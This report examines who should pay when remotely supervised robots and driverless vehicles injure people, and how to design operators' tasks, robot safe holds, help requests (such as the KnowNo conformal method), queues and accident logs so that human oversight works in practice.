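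The EU's AI Act addresses the staffing problem through regulation. The developer of a "high-risk" AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, including by stopping it in a safe state. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It is also unclear how far they will apply to household robots, since machinery has its own EU safety law and road vehicles mostly have theirs.

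The AI Act does not provide compensation for victims. It could help them indirectly in a lawsuit, because a deployer would have trouble claiming that it had arranged effective oversight if its overseer could not possibly have intervened in time. A company might still comply formally by naming a qualified person and giving her a stop button, which would give a victim's lawyer someone to blame but would not make people any safer.

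### Payment without proof of fault

Under strict liability, the deployer pays for the harm its robot causes, whether or not anybody was careless or the robot was defective. The father would have to prove only that the robot injured him and how much harm it did. The deployer would save the full $700 a year by fitting the stop. The operator's conduct would not affect his claim, so his lawyer would have no reason to argue that she was careless.

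Strict liability does not help victims if the deployer is bankrupt, so legislators often combine it with compulsory insurance. Britain's version for automated vehicles, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer to compensate the victim when an insured vehicle causes an accident "when driving itself". Compensation for personal injury has no upper limit, but the court can reduce it if the victim was partly to blame. After paying, the insurer can recover its money from anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer.

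No-fault insurance that covers a vehicle only "when driving itself" leaves a gap when somebody is controlling it from elsewhere. The Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023) advised the British government to close this gap by requiring no-fault insurance for remote driving as well. The victim would receive the same compensation whether the remote worker was driving or only advising. The cyclist hit by a robotaxi after an operator clicked "green" would not have to argue about whether the click counted as driving or advising.

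Groups representing injured people told the Law Commission that, without such insurance, the company, the network provider and the software developer could all blame each other if a car lost its connection and failed to stop safely. A victim who sued all three but won against only one might have to pay the others' legal costs, which could use up the damages. The Law Commission also wanted the insurance to pay if hackers took over the vehicle. It acknowledged that insurers might struggle to cover large-scale terrorism and suggested that the government could become the insurer of last resort.

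After paying the victim, the insurer would need to find out what went wrong. The Law Commission therefore recommended that companies keep basic data for at least 39 months and share what the insurer needs to decide claims fairly. These records could help both the insurer and the operator, for example by showing that the operator's video had frozen.

The insurer's right to recover its money could still be a problem for the operator, because if she was careless, she may be one of the other people "liable for the accident". An insurer would rarely pursue somebody with only $5,000, and normally cannot pursue anyone its own policy covers. But a legislature that wants to protect operators should write that protection into the law.

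Parliament has not settled the matter. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which creates licences for companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board, became law on 20 May 2024. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. The Department for Transport's call for evidence said only that policies "may also need to cover" remote human intervention. TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched* reported that the government would consult again in the second half of 2026 after drafting the detailed rules.

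In Germany, the keeper of a motor vehicle is strictly liable for injuries it causes, up to a statutory limit, and must insure it. Since 2021, German law has also required a human "technical supervisor" for driverless cars, and the keeper's insurance must cover that person. The supervisor does not have to watch the car constantly, but must be able to deactivate it and approve manoeuvres it proposes.

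A separate German regulation permits remote driving for a five-year trial period that began on 1 December 2025. It treats the remote driver as the vehicle's driver. Under German traffic law, a driver is liable for an injury unless she proves that she was not at fault. Compulsory insurance softens this rule, which seems harsh for somebody relying on delayed video. The insurance covers drivers too, so in practice the victim gets paid and the remote driver seldom has to pay personally.

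California has focused on the company's ability to pay and its compliance with traffic law. Its 2018 rules for testing cars without a driver on board required the remote operator to hold the right class of licence, and the company to show that it could pay a $5 million judgment. Since July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has allowed police to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The notice does not establish who must compensate an injured person.

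These insurance rules all apply to vehicles on roads, so none would require the owner or deployer of a household humanoid to insure it.

### Manufacturer residual liability

Liability can also depend on who was careless. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule called "manufacturer residual liability". If only the operator was careless, the operator pays for the harm. If only the victim was careless, the victim bears the loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect. If both were careless, one of them bears the loss or they share it, depending on the country's negligence rules.

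Guerra and colleagues are mainly concerned with "design limitations", which are accidents that happen when a robot meets a situation its designers did not foresee. A robot that hits a man because it has never encountered someone leaning across a table for his glasses may not be legally defective, but more research might have prevented the accident. Courts can often check whether an operator ignored an alert, but they have much more trouble deciding how much a manufacturer should have spent on research. Guerra and colleagues therefore use negligence to make operators and victims careful, and leave the remaining losses with the manufacturer so that it has a reason to find safer designs.

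In their model, the expected cost of injuries is:

(w × z / r) × p × L

Here w is how much the operator uses the robot, z is how much potential victims do things that expose them to it, and r is the manufacturer's spending on research. L is the harm an accident causes, and p is a probability that falls as the operator and victim take more care. Doubling the use of the robot doubles the expected harm, while doubling research spending halves it.

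A manufacturer that pays for these injuries has a total cost of r + wzpL/r, which is lowest when r² = wzpL. Suppose wzpL is 100, with money in millions of dollars.

| Research spending | Expected cost of injuries | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| $20 million | $5 million | $25 million |

The manufacturer would spend $10 million, which is also the best choice for society. Without liability, it would spend less. Operators and victims stay careful to avoid bearing the loss, so in theory the manufacturer pays for all the accidents that still happen.

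Guerra and colleagues also argue that safer robots would be cheaper, because a manufacturer has to recover its liability costs through prices. Buyers would therefore not need to know which robot was safer. In the table, safer robots are cheaper up to $10 million of research, after which extra safety costs more than it saves. They add that the manufacturer would have a reason to update or replace old robots, or to lease robots instead of selling them, because it would still be paying for the injuries they caused.

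Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that careful operators may use robots too much under this rule, because they pay nothing for accidents. They suggest that the manufacturer could record how much each robot works and charge for the risk. If an hour of table-clearing creates 20 cents of expected harm, the manufacturer would add 20 cents to the hourly price. A household that valued the extra hour at only 10 cents would then do without it. A guest who sits near the robot pays no such fee, which is one reason Guerra and colleagues call the rule "second-best".

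### Does the model fit a control room?

Guerra and colleagues use "operator" for whoever uses the robot, including someone who only maintains it or responds to its warnings. In remote supervision, this role is split between an employee, who watches the screen, and the deployer, who decides how much the robots work and how many of them she watches. If the deployer counts as the operator, assigning the employee too many homes is the deployer's own negligence, and the rule works fairly well. If the employee counts as the operator, the court examines her conduct first.

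*Liability or No Liability?* (Parisi, 2023) extends the idea to any third party that controls part of the risk, such as the company that maintains a toll road. A deployer that sets the number of screens fits that description better than the manufacturer. The extended rule could make the deployer pay when neither the employee nor the victim was careless.

The rule also depends on courts recognising careful behaviour. A careful supervisor can miss a sizeable share of rare failures, and a court that treated every miss as negligence would shift much of the manufacturer's liability to operators. As with vicarious liability, a manufacturer that expected to pay for only half of all injuries would not install the $400 stop, so the court's mistake would harm future victims as well as the operator.

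Manufacturers would have a reason to encourage this mistake. Guerra and colleagues expect them to build recording equipment into robots to help prove that operators or victims were negligent, and see this as an advantage because it gives people another reason to be careful. The equipment is less reassuring if the manufacturer chooses what it records and the operator cannot see the full log.

Another difficulty is that the operator may be unable to pay for the harm she causes. *Liability for Robots* (2021), an earlier draft of the model, states that the rule's efficiency does not depend on the operator's financial assets. This is reasonable for accidents in which the operator was careful, since the manufacturer pays for those. But a careless operator with $5,000 cannot pay for a $100,000 injury, and under this rule the manufacturer owes the victim nothing for it. She also has less reason to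 be careful than somebody who could lose the full amount. An employer or insurer would have to cover what she cannot pay.

The rule would work well for a company such as 1X, which makes its robot and employs the people who operate it. 1X would pay as the manufacturer if its operator was careful and as her employer if she was careless. The father would get paid either way, and 1X would gain nothing by arguing about her conduct. Where an outside vendor employs the operator, as with the Japanese shop robots, the manufacturer would pay only if she was careful and the vendor only if she was careless. The manufacturer would therefore have a reason to argue that she was careless, and the vendor that she was careful.

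### Judging the software as if it were a person

In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and the law professor William Widen ask legislators to create a legal fiction called the "computer driver". A jury would compare the vehicle's behaviour with that of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. If the vehicle did worse, the computer driver would be negligent and the manufacturer would have to pay.

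A cyclist hit by a robotaxi that ran a red light could then make much the same case as against a human driver, without paying an expert to find a fault in the code. Product liability would still exist, but *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) argues that it should not be the only remedy for everyday crashes. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) adds a reason specific to the United States, where the states traditionally regulate drivers and the federal government regulates vehicle equipment. Treating the software as mere equipment could therefore move decisions about liability away from the states.

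Under Koopman's preferred rule, the software is at fault if it accepts bad advice from a remote assistant. If the software cannot handle a situation, it should hand full control to a qualified human driver and keep the vehicle safe until that driver has taken over. If remote driving would not be safe either, the company should put a safety driver in the vehicle.

He also recommends that states hold the manufacturer primarily responsible for any accident in which a remote human was not fully controlling the vehicle with a steering wheel and pedals. Remote operators of every kind would need the right licence, documented training and regular skill tests. Companies would have to log who took part in each remote session, and operators would have to work within a specified jurisdiction, such as the state where the vehicles run.

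Koopman's rule would take much of the pressure off remote assistants, though he wants negligent or reckless operators to remain legally accountable. He also predicts that companies will eventually let chatbots answer requests for assistance. Replacing people with chatbots would not reduce the manufacturer's liability under his rule, because it would be liable for accepting a bad answer from either.

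Liability is harder to assign when a human and a machine share control. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman divide operation into testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional modes, with rules for when responsibility passes between the machine and the human. They also want clear limits on findings of contributory negligence, so that a company cannot escape liability simply because the interaction between human and machine was complicated. These limits would matter a lot to a remote supervisor, because she would be little better off than under existing law if responsibility passed to her as soon as a dangerous movement appeared on her screen.

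A jury could apply the same comparison in a dining room by asking whether a careful waiter carrying those plates would have hit the father. If not, the company would pay, whatever the operator was doing. But if the father had leaned over so suddenly that any waiter would have hit him, he would receive nothing under this rule, though strict liability would still compensate him. The comparison would also be less useful for harm that no waiter could cause, such as a robot falling over when somebody cuts its power.

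### Criminal charges against operators

Even a deployer that pays for every injury cannot protect its operator from a criminal conviction. The Law Commission's proposed definition of a remote driver covers anyone who steers, brakes or accelerates, or who monitors the vehicle so that she can intervene immediately for safety. Remote supervisors therefore count as drivers who would be responsible for the whole driving task, and they could face charges ranging from causing death by dangerous driving to using a car with bald tyres. A remote assistant faces much less criminal liability.

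The Law Commission thought this could be unfair and proposed a defence for remote drivers who work for a licensed organisation. The driver would not be guilty if a competent and careful driver "in the remote driver's circumstances" would not have known about the problem, or would not have avoided the offence. The comparison is with a driver who has the same workstation and signal, even if both are poor.

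For example, a remote driver would have a defence if other staff were supposed to check the tyres and she could not have known that they were bald. If the system had warned her, the court would ask how a careful driver would have responded. If a car lost its connection, drifted into the opposite lane and hit something just after the connection returned, the court would ask what a careful driver could have done in the time available.

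The number of vehicles a supervisor must watch should logically count among her circumstances too, although the Law Commission's summary does not mention it. Under the Commission's advice, if an operator succeeded with this defence, the regulator would investigate what had gone wrong and consider penalties for the company, which could include fines and the loss of its licence. It would be a separate crime for a company to hide or misrepresent safety information when applying for a licence.

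The 2024 Act did not include this defence. It does give immunity from many driving offences to a person who sits in an authorised self-driving car and may have to take over, while the car is driving itself. The car must give her enough time to take control, continue safely in the meantime, and deal with the situation if she does not respond. The Act does not specify how many seconds she must have, but an international regulation on automated lane-keeping requires at least ten. A remote supervisor who has less than one second to press a button has a stronger case for such protection, but British law does not yet provide it.

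The Department for Transport asked some of the right questions about remote assistants when it called for evidence on their training, their working hours and how many vehicles one person should be allowed to support at once. A legal limit on that number could protect operators and the public before an accident happens, provided regulators based it on tests of how many vehicles people can handle.

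### Moral hazard, cost and distance

The usual objection to protecting an operator from liability is moral hazard, meaning that she may well take less care if somebody else pays for the harm. But her employer can still train her, check her work and dismiss her, and German law shows that recourse can remain for serious misconduct. In the example, expected harm would rise by $100 a year if she made no effort at all, while the stop reduces it by $700.

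Moral hazard may be a bigger problem for an insured company. If its premium is the same with or without the stop, the company saves nothing by fitting it. One remedy is to make the company pay part of each claim. If it pays the first $20,000, the stop saves it $140 a year directly, and the insurer would have to cut the premium by at least $260 to make the stop worth buying. The insurer could afford that because the stop would save it $560 a year in expected claims.

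The insurer can offer such a discount only if it knows how the robots and the control room work. Shashoua reports in *Remote intervention for self-driving cars creates insurance risks* that data from driverless cars can help insurers price the risk. Insurers of household robots would need similar data, including how many robots each operator watches.

Under strict liability, the company in the example would pay $700 a year for each robot with the stop fitted: $400 for the stop and $300 for expected injuries. That is about 12% of a NEO subscription at $499 a month, and developers can fairly object to the expense. Without liability, customers and their guests would bear $1,000 of expected harm, so the rule moves the cost to the company and lowers the total.

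The objection is stronger when the robot replaces a person who is more dangerous. Suppose a human helper causes $1,500 of expected harm a year, but her employer pays for only $300 of it because most of the accidents are nobody's fault. The robot would be safer but cost its company $400 more in damages and precautions. A legislature that imposed strict liability only for robot accidents could slow the adoption of robots even where they would prevent injuries. Koopman and Widen's rule largely avoids this problem by holding the machine to the same standard as a careful person, although some injured people would then go uncompensated.

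Rules also have to work when the operator is abroad. The Law Commission heard that companies might run British vehicles from Estonia or Belarus to save on wages. Drivers abroad would be difficult to test or prosecute, regulators could not inspect the control centre, and a foreign company might have no British assets to pay a fine. The Law Commission concluded that remote driving from abroad should be a crime and police should be able to seize the vehicles.

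A ban makes sense for an operator who could steer a car into a crowd. It is harder to justify for an operator in Manila who tells a stationary shop robot which tea to load, and it would put her out of work. For lower-risk work, a country could instead require a local company to accept liability, keep the records and buy the insurance. An injured person could then claim against that company without having to find out where the operator was.

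## Which designs give the operator a task a person can do

A company that has to pay for injuries still needs to know what to change. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into job design, cites a test by Sterz and colleagues. A person oversees a machine effectively only if she can influence what it does, knows enough about the situation, can keep her attention on the task, and intends to do it well. The operator in the dining-room example intends to do well, but her stop command arrives too late, she sees the situation only in eight small pictures, and her attention fades. Telling her to try harder would not fix any of these problems, and each needs a different remedy.

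### Keeping a watcher alert

If attention fades with time, the obvious remedy is a shorter watch. EU aviation security rules normally limit airport baggage screeners, who face the same problem, to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray image review. A control room that alternated 20 minutes of watching with 10 minutes of other work would need one and a half people per seat, although operators could spend those 10 minutes answering queries from the robots.

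Rotating operators can keep their performance from declining, but it can't raise performance above the starting level. In the earlier signal-detection example, perfect rotation would keep the operator's hit rate at 63% instead of letting it fall to 44%. Each shift change also brings in an operator who doesn't know what the previous one has noticed, such as a child playing under a table in one of the houses, so the two should overlap for a minute.

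Airports also test screeners during ordinary work. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then shows whether the screener spotted it. Screeners therefore see images of weapons more often, which should help because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

The same example shows roughly how much test clips could help. When only one pass in 100,000 was dangerous, the operator's best threshold caught 6.5% of the dangerous passes. Suppose the deployer adds one test clip per 1,000 passes and treats a missed test as seriously as a missed injury. If the operator can't tell tests from real events, her best threshold now catches 63%. At 240 passes an hour, that means about two tests per eight-hour shift. She would also make about four needless stops an hour, compared with almost none before.

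Live video is harder to alter safely than an X-ray, because a fake arm added to the video of a dining room could hide a real one. A deployer could instead show the operator recorded failures in the video feed of a robot that is charging.

The tests also measure how well the control room works. Twenty operators who each see two tests a shift produce 800 results in 20 working days, enough to estimate a hit rate of 63% to within about 3 percentage points. A single operator's 40 results leave a margin of about 15 points, so a manager who used them to dismiss the worst performer would often be dismissing someone who had only been unlucky.

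Another approach is to have the operator make decisions instead of watching a screen. Endsley and Kiris found that people who kept part of the decision recovered better when automation failed. The decisions should concern the same robot, though. Volunteers in the complacency experiment overlooked most of a reliable system's failures when they had other tasks, so filling quiet periods with unrelated work could make an operator more likely to miss failures.

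For example, she could approve each trip before the robot picks up the plates. If a trip takes her 20 seconds to check and a dinner needs ten trips, checking eight dinners takes about 27 minutes of her evening. She would have time to notice that the route passes close to the father's chair, but she could not foresee that he would lean over for his glasses.

### Stopping before anyone answers

Only a system on the robot can react in time to the father's sudden movement. Suppose a sensor on the arm needs 0.1 seconds to detect him and start braking, and the arm slows at 2 metres per second squared, like the robot in the earlier timing example. Moving at 1 metre per second, the arm travels 10 centimetres before it brakes and another 25 while braking. It started 40 centimetres from his face, so it stops 5 centimetres away.

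Slowing down near people helps even more. At a quarter of that speed, the arm needs only about 4 centimetres to stop, and if it hits someone, it carries a sixteenth of the energy. Industrial robot standards already use this idea, called "speed and separation monitoring", and also limit how hard a robot can press on a person. The delay for a household may be small. If each of ten trips includes 3 metres near people, dropping from 1 metre per second to 0.25 adds 90 seconds to clearing the table.

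These protections should not depend on the operator's answer. If she tells the robot the way is clear, it should still stop when its sensor detects somebody. She then cannot cause a collision by misreading a picture, and nobody can later claim that her approval switched off the safeguard.

A stop that nobody can override can leave the robot stuck beside the stove because a sensor mistook steam for a hand. Worse, the robot might stop with its gripper closed on somebody's fingers. The developer can allow a few slow movements that reduce the danger, such as opening the gripper or backing away, without letting the operator resume the original task.

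A robot should enter a safe hold before requesting advice. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian had sent an alert to its remote centre, but moved again before anyone answered. Waiting would have given the operator time, though not necessarily the right information. Koopman imagines that the car had waited and an operator had approved pulling over, then ignored the signs that it was dragging somebody. He asks how many people would consider that operator blameless. For the hold to help, the operator needs to see whatever made the robot stop, including anything beneath the robot.

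A hold also costs time, because a humanoid might have to put down the plates and step out of a doorway first.

### What the safety rules expect of a supervisor

EU machinery law already requires several of these measures for machines that move around by themselves. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which was due to apply from January 2027, defines a "supervisory function" as remote surveillance that is not permanent. The consolidated text (EUR-Lex, 2026) requires the machine to perform its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement, and to keep performing them even when a supervisor gives it an order.

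The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The system must allow this only when she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. It must give her a complete and accurate view and alert her to present or impending dangers that require her to intervene. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

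The machine must either travel within an enclosed and protected zone or carry devices that detect people, pets and obstacles nearby. The risk assessment may call for both. A private dining room is not an enclosed zone, so a robot there would need the detection devices.

This supervisor has a much more reasonable job than the operator in the dining-room example. The machine protects people by itself and alerts her when she needs to act, so she does not have to spot a rare movement on one of eight screens. The clauses on supervision set no maximum number of machines per person, but a deployer would struggle to argue that eight thumbnails give anyone a "complete and accurate view". In this report's terms, her role falls between supervision and assistance.

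An operator who assists a machine by choosing a new route does more than stop or start it, so a regulator might say that she is not using the supervisory function. The regulation has a separate category, "driver", that includes someone who guides a machine by remote control. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if an expected validation signal does not arrive in time.

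These rules are less certain to cover a household humanoid, because the regulation excludes some electrical appliances for domestic use. They also cannot make a machine warn its supervisor about a danger the machine has not detected.

The International Organization for Standardization is preparing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, such as two-legged humanoids. It could serve as a model for household robots but would not automatically apply to them.

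### How a robot turns uncertainty into a question

A safe hold is useful only if the robot detects when it should stop and ask the operator. Asking about everything would defeat the purpose of automating the robot. A rule that it asks only when its confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 80%, works badly because AI models are often confident when they are wrong.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called KnowNo that sets the level from experience. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that replaces a single answer with a set of answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate.

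Suppose a customer points at some plates and tells the robot to put them away. A large language model that plans the robot's next step writes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The system gives all five back to the model as a multiple-choice question and records the probability the model assigns to each. In this invented case, the probabilities are dishwasher 48%, sink 31%, cupboard 12%, bin 4% and unlisted 5%.

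The developer has already run the model on a set of practice jobs, called the calibration set, and had a person label the right answer to each. For every practice job, the developer calculates how badly the model did:

score = 1 − (probability the model gave to the right answer)

With N practice jobs and an acceptable error rate of ε, the developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the score q in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. In a new job, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q.

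With 99 practice jobs and an error rate of 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.75, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 25%. Dishwasher and sink both qualify, so it asks, "Dishwasher or sink?" If only the dishwasher had qualified, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

The guarantee depends on the new job coming from the same mix as the practice jobs. Its score is then equally likely to land in any of 100 places among theirs, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest practice score, in which case the right answer is in the set. This holds even if the model's stated probabilities are poor. The 90% is an average over possible sets of practice jobs, and an unlucky set could give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues made that unlikely by using 400 practice jobs and a stricter internal setting. Labelling the jobs took between an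 hour and a half and four hours.

In one experiment, a robot in an office kitchen received deliberately ambiguous instructions, such as putting "the bowl" in the microwave when one bowl was plastic and the other metal. The target was to choose a correct plan in 85% of trials. With KnowNo, the robot did so in 87% and asked for help in 67%. A simpler method with the same success rate asked for help in 81%, while a robot that never asked was right in 62%. KnowNo can make up for a worse model by giving the operator more work. When Ren and colleagues substituted a model with a strong bias towards certain answer letters, the system still reached its target, but it asked for help in 86% of trials.

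The robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks, because it sometimes chose correctly and then failed to carry out the plan. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot has correctly identified the objects around it, that it can perform whatever it chooses, and that the person answers correctly. If an operator answered 5% of questions wrongly and the robot asked in 67% of jobs, her mistakes would add about 3 percentage points to the failure rate. A deployer that advertised the guarantee without saying that it depends on correct answers could blame her alone for those failures, even if it had given her a bad picture to judge from.

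An 85% success rate is also far too low to protect people from injury. The guarantee is an average over all jobs, so a robot could meet it while failing in every dangerous one, as long as those were rare. A stricter target needs more data. For an error rate of one in 1,000, the formula requires at least 999 practice jobs. With fewer, the set has to include every option, so the robot asks the operator every time.

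### Asking for an answer or asking for a takeover

KnowNo can determine which bowl the user means, but it doesn't check whether the robot can pick it up. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) adds that check. The robot arm generates ten possible movements, and a second model predicts the result of each. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes the predicted results and selects among them, with "none of the above" as an option.

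The robot again uses conformal prediction to select which options to keep. If one movement remains, the robot performs it. If several options remain, it asks the user what they want. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control and later learns from the correction.

This division of work is sensible because the customer knows best where the plates go, while a trained operator is better placed to free a stuck gripper. Sending questions about the kitchen to the customer would also spare the operator from guessing.

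In a task where a robot put a cup in one of two bins, one design required people to intervene for 6% of the robot's steps. The figure was 10% when a person watched and took over at will, and 16% when disagreement among several models triggered a request for help. In a harder task, fitting a table leg into a hole, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%, in the same order. The comparison understates the first design's advantage over a human watcher because it counts only the steps the watcher controlled, not the time spent watching.

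After learning from corrections, the robot succeeded in 85% of the cup trials, matching the target, but fell somewhat short of it with the table leg. Each task had only 40 trials. Yuan and colleagues also assumed that the predicted results and their descriptions were accurate. If the prediction leaves out a man leaning across the table, "none of the above" may never look like the right answer.

### When the robot does not know that it needs help

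The ranking argument fails when the new job is unlike the practice jobs. A model calibrated in tidy test kitchens may give similar confidence scores in a cluttered one but be wrong much more often, and the calculation of q will not reveal the increase in errors.

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) tested ways to predict when a robot arm in a toy kitchen would need help. A model turned camera images and instructions directly into movements, and an annotator marked each step at which the robot was making no progress and needed help. They trained a small classifier to predict those steps from the model's uncertainty and compared it with a conformal threshold that was meant to miss no more than 20% of such steps. They then moved the objects and introduced new ones.

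| Method | Conditions | Steps needing help that it flagged | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Familiar | 78% | 80% |
| Trained classifier | New objects and layouts | 43% | 73% |
| Conformal threshold | Familiar | 82% | 32% |
| Conformal threshold | New objects and layouts | 75% | 45% |

The conformal threshold met its target in familiar conditions, but two-thirds of its requests were unnecessary. In new conditions it missed 25%, and the classifier missed more than half. The classifier did much better when Karli and colleagues counted whole attempts instead of steps, identifying 91% of the attempts that failed in new conditions. That may be good enough when a failure means dropped cutlery, but it is much less useful when the arm could hit somebody, because the alarm can sound at any point in the attempt, including after the collision.

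Other guarantees cover only false alarms. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets its alarm threshold using only recordings of successful runs. This limits how often the alarm sounds when nothing is wrong, but doesn't guarantee how many real failures it catches. According to the paper, even this limit doesn't strictly hold in use, because surroundings and operators' behaviour change, parts wear out and sensors drift.

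The father needed a safeguard, such as the sensor on the arm, that works when the planning software is wrong but reports high confidence. A better question would not have protected him, because nothing triggered the robot to ask one.

A separate sensor adds more if it fails for different reasons than the robot's own detection system. Suppose the robot recognises 60 of 100 dangerous movements and stops. A separate sensor that catches 95% of the other 40 leaves two. If the robot and the sensor rely on the same steamed-up camera, the sensor might catch only half of the 40, leaving 20. An operator who caught 63% of the 40 would leave about 15, if she had time to act on what she saw.

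Operators could also look for silent failures afterwards by reviewing recordings of jobs in which the robot did not ask for help. They could replay anything that looked odd, because nobody's safety would depend on their speed. If an operator checked 300 randomly chosen jobs and found no problem, the deployer could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such jobs had one. This would catch common mistakes, but showing with the same confidence that a danger occurs less than once in 100,000 jobs would take about 300,000 reviews. People in the house could catch problems sooner, and they should be able to stop the robot by voice or with a button.

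### Choices that mean something

When a robot requests help, its software also determines which responses the operator can choose. In the simulated drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants whom the software limited to one action felt less responsible for the final crash, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. In the first nine flights, the software always left the right action available. Unsurprisingly, participants with one action were faster and more accurate in those flights. Cutting the choice from six actions to four or two made no significant difference to accuracy or speed.

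Performance improved only in the design that left the person nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues ask whether human oversight should be required in such cases. They also warn against "pseudo-choices", which leave an overseer with options that cannot help. Participants could always reject all the actions, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them could not save the drone.

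Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, report more results from what appears to be the same experiment. Having only one available action made participants feel less autonomous and made the task seem less meaningful, and both effects grew over the ten flights. Among participants with at least two actions, those who felt more autonomous also decided more accurately, although doing well may have made them feel more autonomous. The sessions lasted about 40 minutes, so the effects of doing such work for a year can only be inferred.

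A question such as "dishwasher or sink?" gives the operator a real choice, but a "confirm" button does not if the operator has no information that the robot lacks and no workable alternative. When software has already established that only one action is safe, the developer should let the robot take it without recording an operator's approval.

### How many robots, and which one first

An operator can't keep up with even good questions when too many arrive at once. Capping the number of robots per operator shortens the wait for help, but the deployer has to employ more people. The table uses the earlier example, in which a robot works for 24 minutes and then needs one minute of help, on average, and both times vary randomly.

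| Robots per operator | Time spent helping | Average wait for help | Operators on duty for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32% | 21 seconds | 125 |
| 12 | 47% | 41 seconds | 83 |
| 20 | 74% | 1 minute 55 seconds | 50 |

Sharing requests can shorten the wait without extra staff. If two operators share 16 robots instead of taking eight each, the average wait falls from 21 seconds to about 5.

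A limit on the number of robots per operator must depend on what the operator has to do. Eight robots may be manageable if each can wait safely until the operator responds, but far too many if she has to notice a sudden movement. If a regulator set a single limit for all remote operators, it would probably be too strict for some companies and too lenient for others.

Urgent requests should also go first in the queue. A robot with its gripper closed on a person's hand should come before one that needs an operator to choose which tea to load. With 20 robots per operator, an urgent request at the back of the queue would wait nearly two minutes on average. At the front, it would wait about 43 seconds for the operator to finish her current task. If she could put the robot she was already helping into a safe hold and switch immediately, there would be almost no wait.

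Ranking requests by risk can fail when a robot misclassifies a problem. If it reports a trapped hand as a jammed gripper, the request could wait longer than under a first-come rule, because requests ranked as more urgent keep going ahead of it. The deployer can reduce this risk by raising a request's priority the longer it waits, and by letting people in the house mark it as urgent.

### Records of what the operator saw

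After an accident, the operator and the company may disagree about whether she could have prevented it. The logs that Koopman recommends would identify her, but her name alone could make it easier to blame her without helping anyone decide whether she could have prevented the accident.

A fair record would include the picture as it appeared on the operator's screen, with any freezing or blurring, and what was on her other screens. It would show any prompt the robot sent, the options listed, her choice, and when her command reached the robot. It should also cover the employer's decisions, including how many robots she was supervising, how long she had been working, and what response time her manager expected.

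The robot's clock and the console's clock have to agree, because a mismatch can make an operator who responded in time look late. Suppose the operator had 0.85 seconds to press the button after the picture appeared on her screen, and the logs put her press 0.95 seconds after it. If the picture's time comes from the robot, and the console that recorded her press was running 0.2 seconds ahead, she pressed after 0.75 seconds. She was in time, and the investigation should turn to why the robot did not stop.

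Detailed records can also harm the operators they might protect. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, warns that logs and reviews may demonstrate control only on paper. Operators who expect a review may start working with it in mind. They can remain formally responsible while losing the practical ability to interrupt the system or disagree with it. Longo argues from the literature rather than from an experiment, but the risk is plausible. An operator who knows that her manager counts needless stops, for example, may hesitate before pressing the button.

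Customers also have a privacy interest, since a complete record would include hours of video from inside their homes. A robot could overwrite its recordings every few minutes and save them only after an injury, an emergency stop or a complaint. This protects privacy but loses the recordings of some near misses that nobody noticed.

A company could keep accident records separate from the data it uses to measure productivity and store them where neither the operator's manager nor the robot's developer can edit them. The operator should receive a copy before anyone interviews her about the accident. The record should also show who received any earlier warnings she gave about the robot and how they responded.
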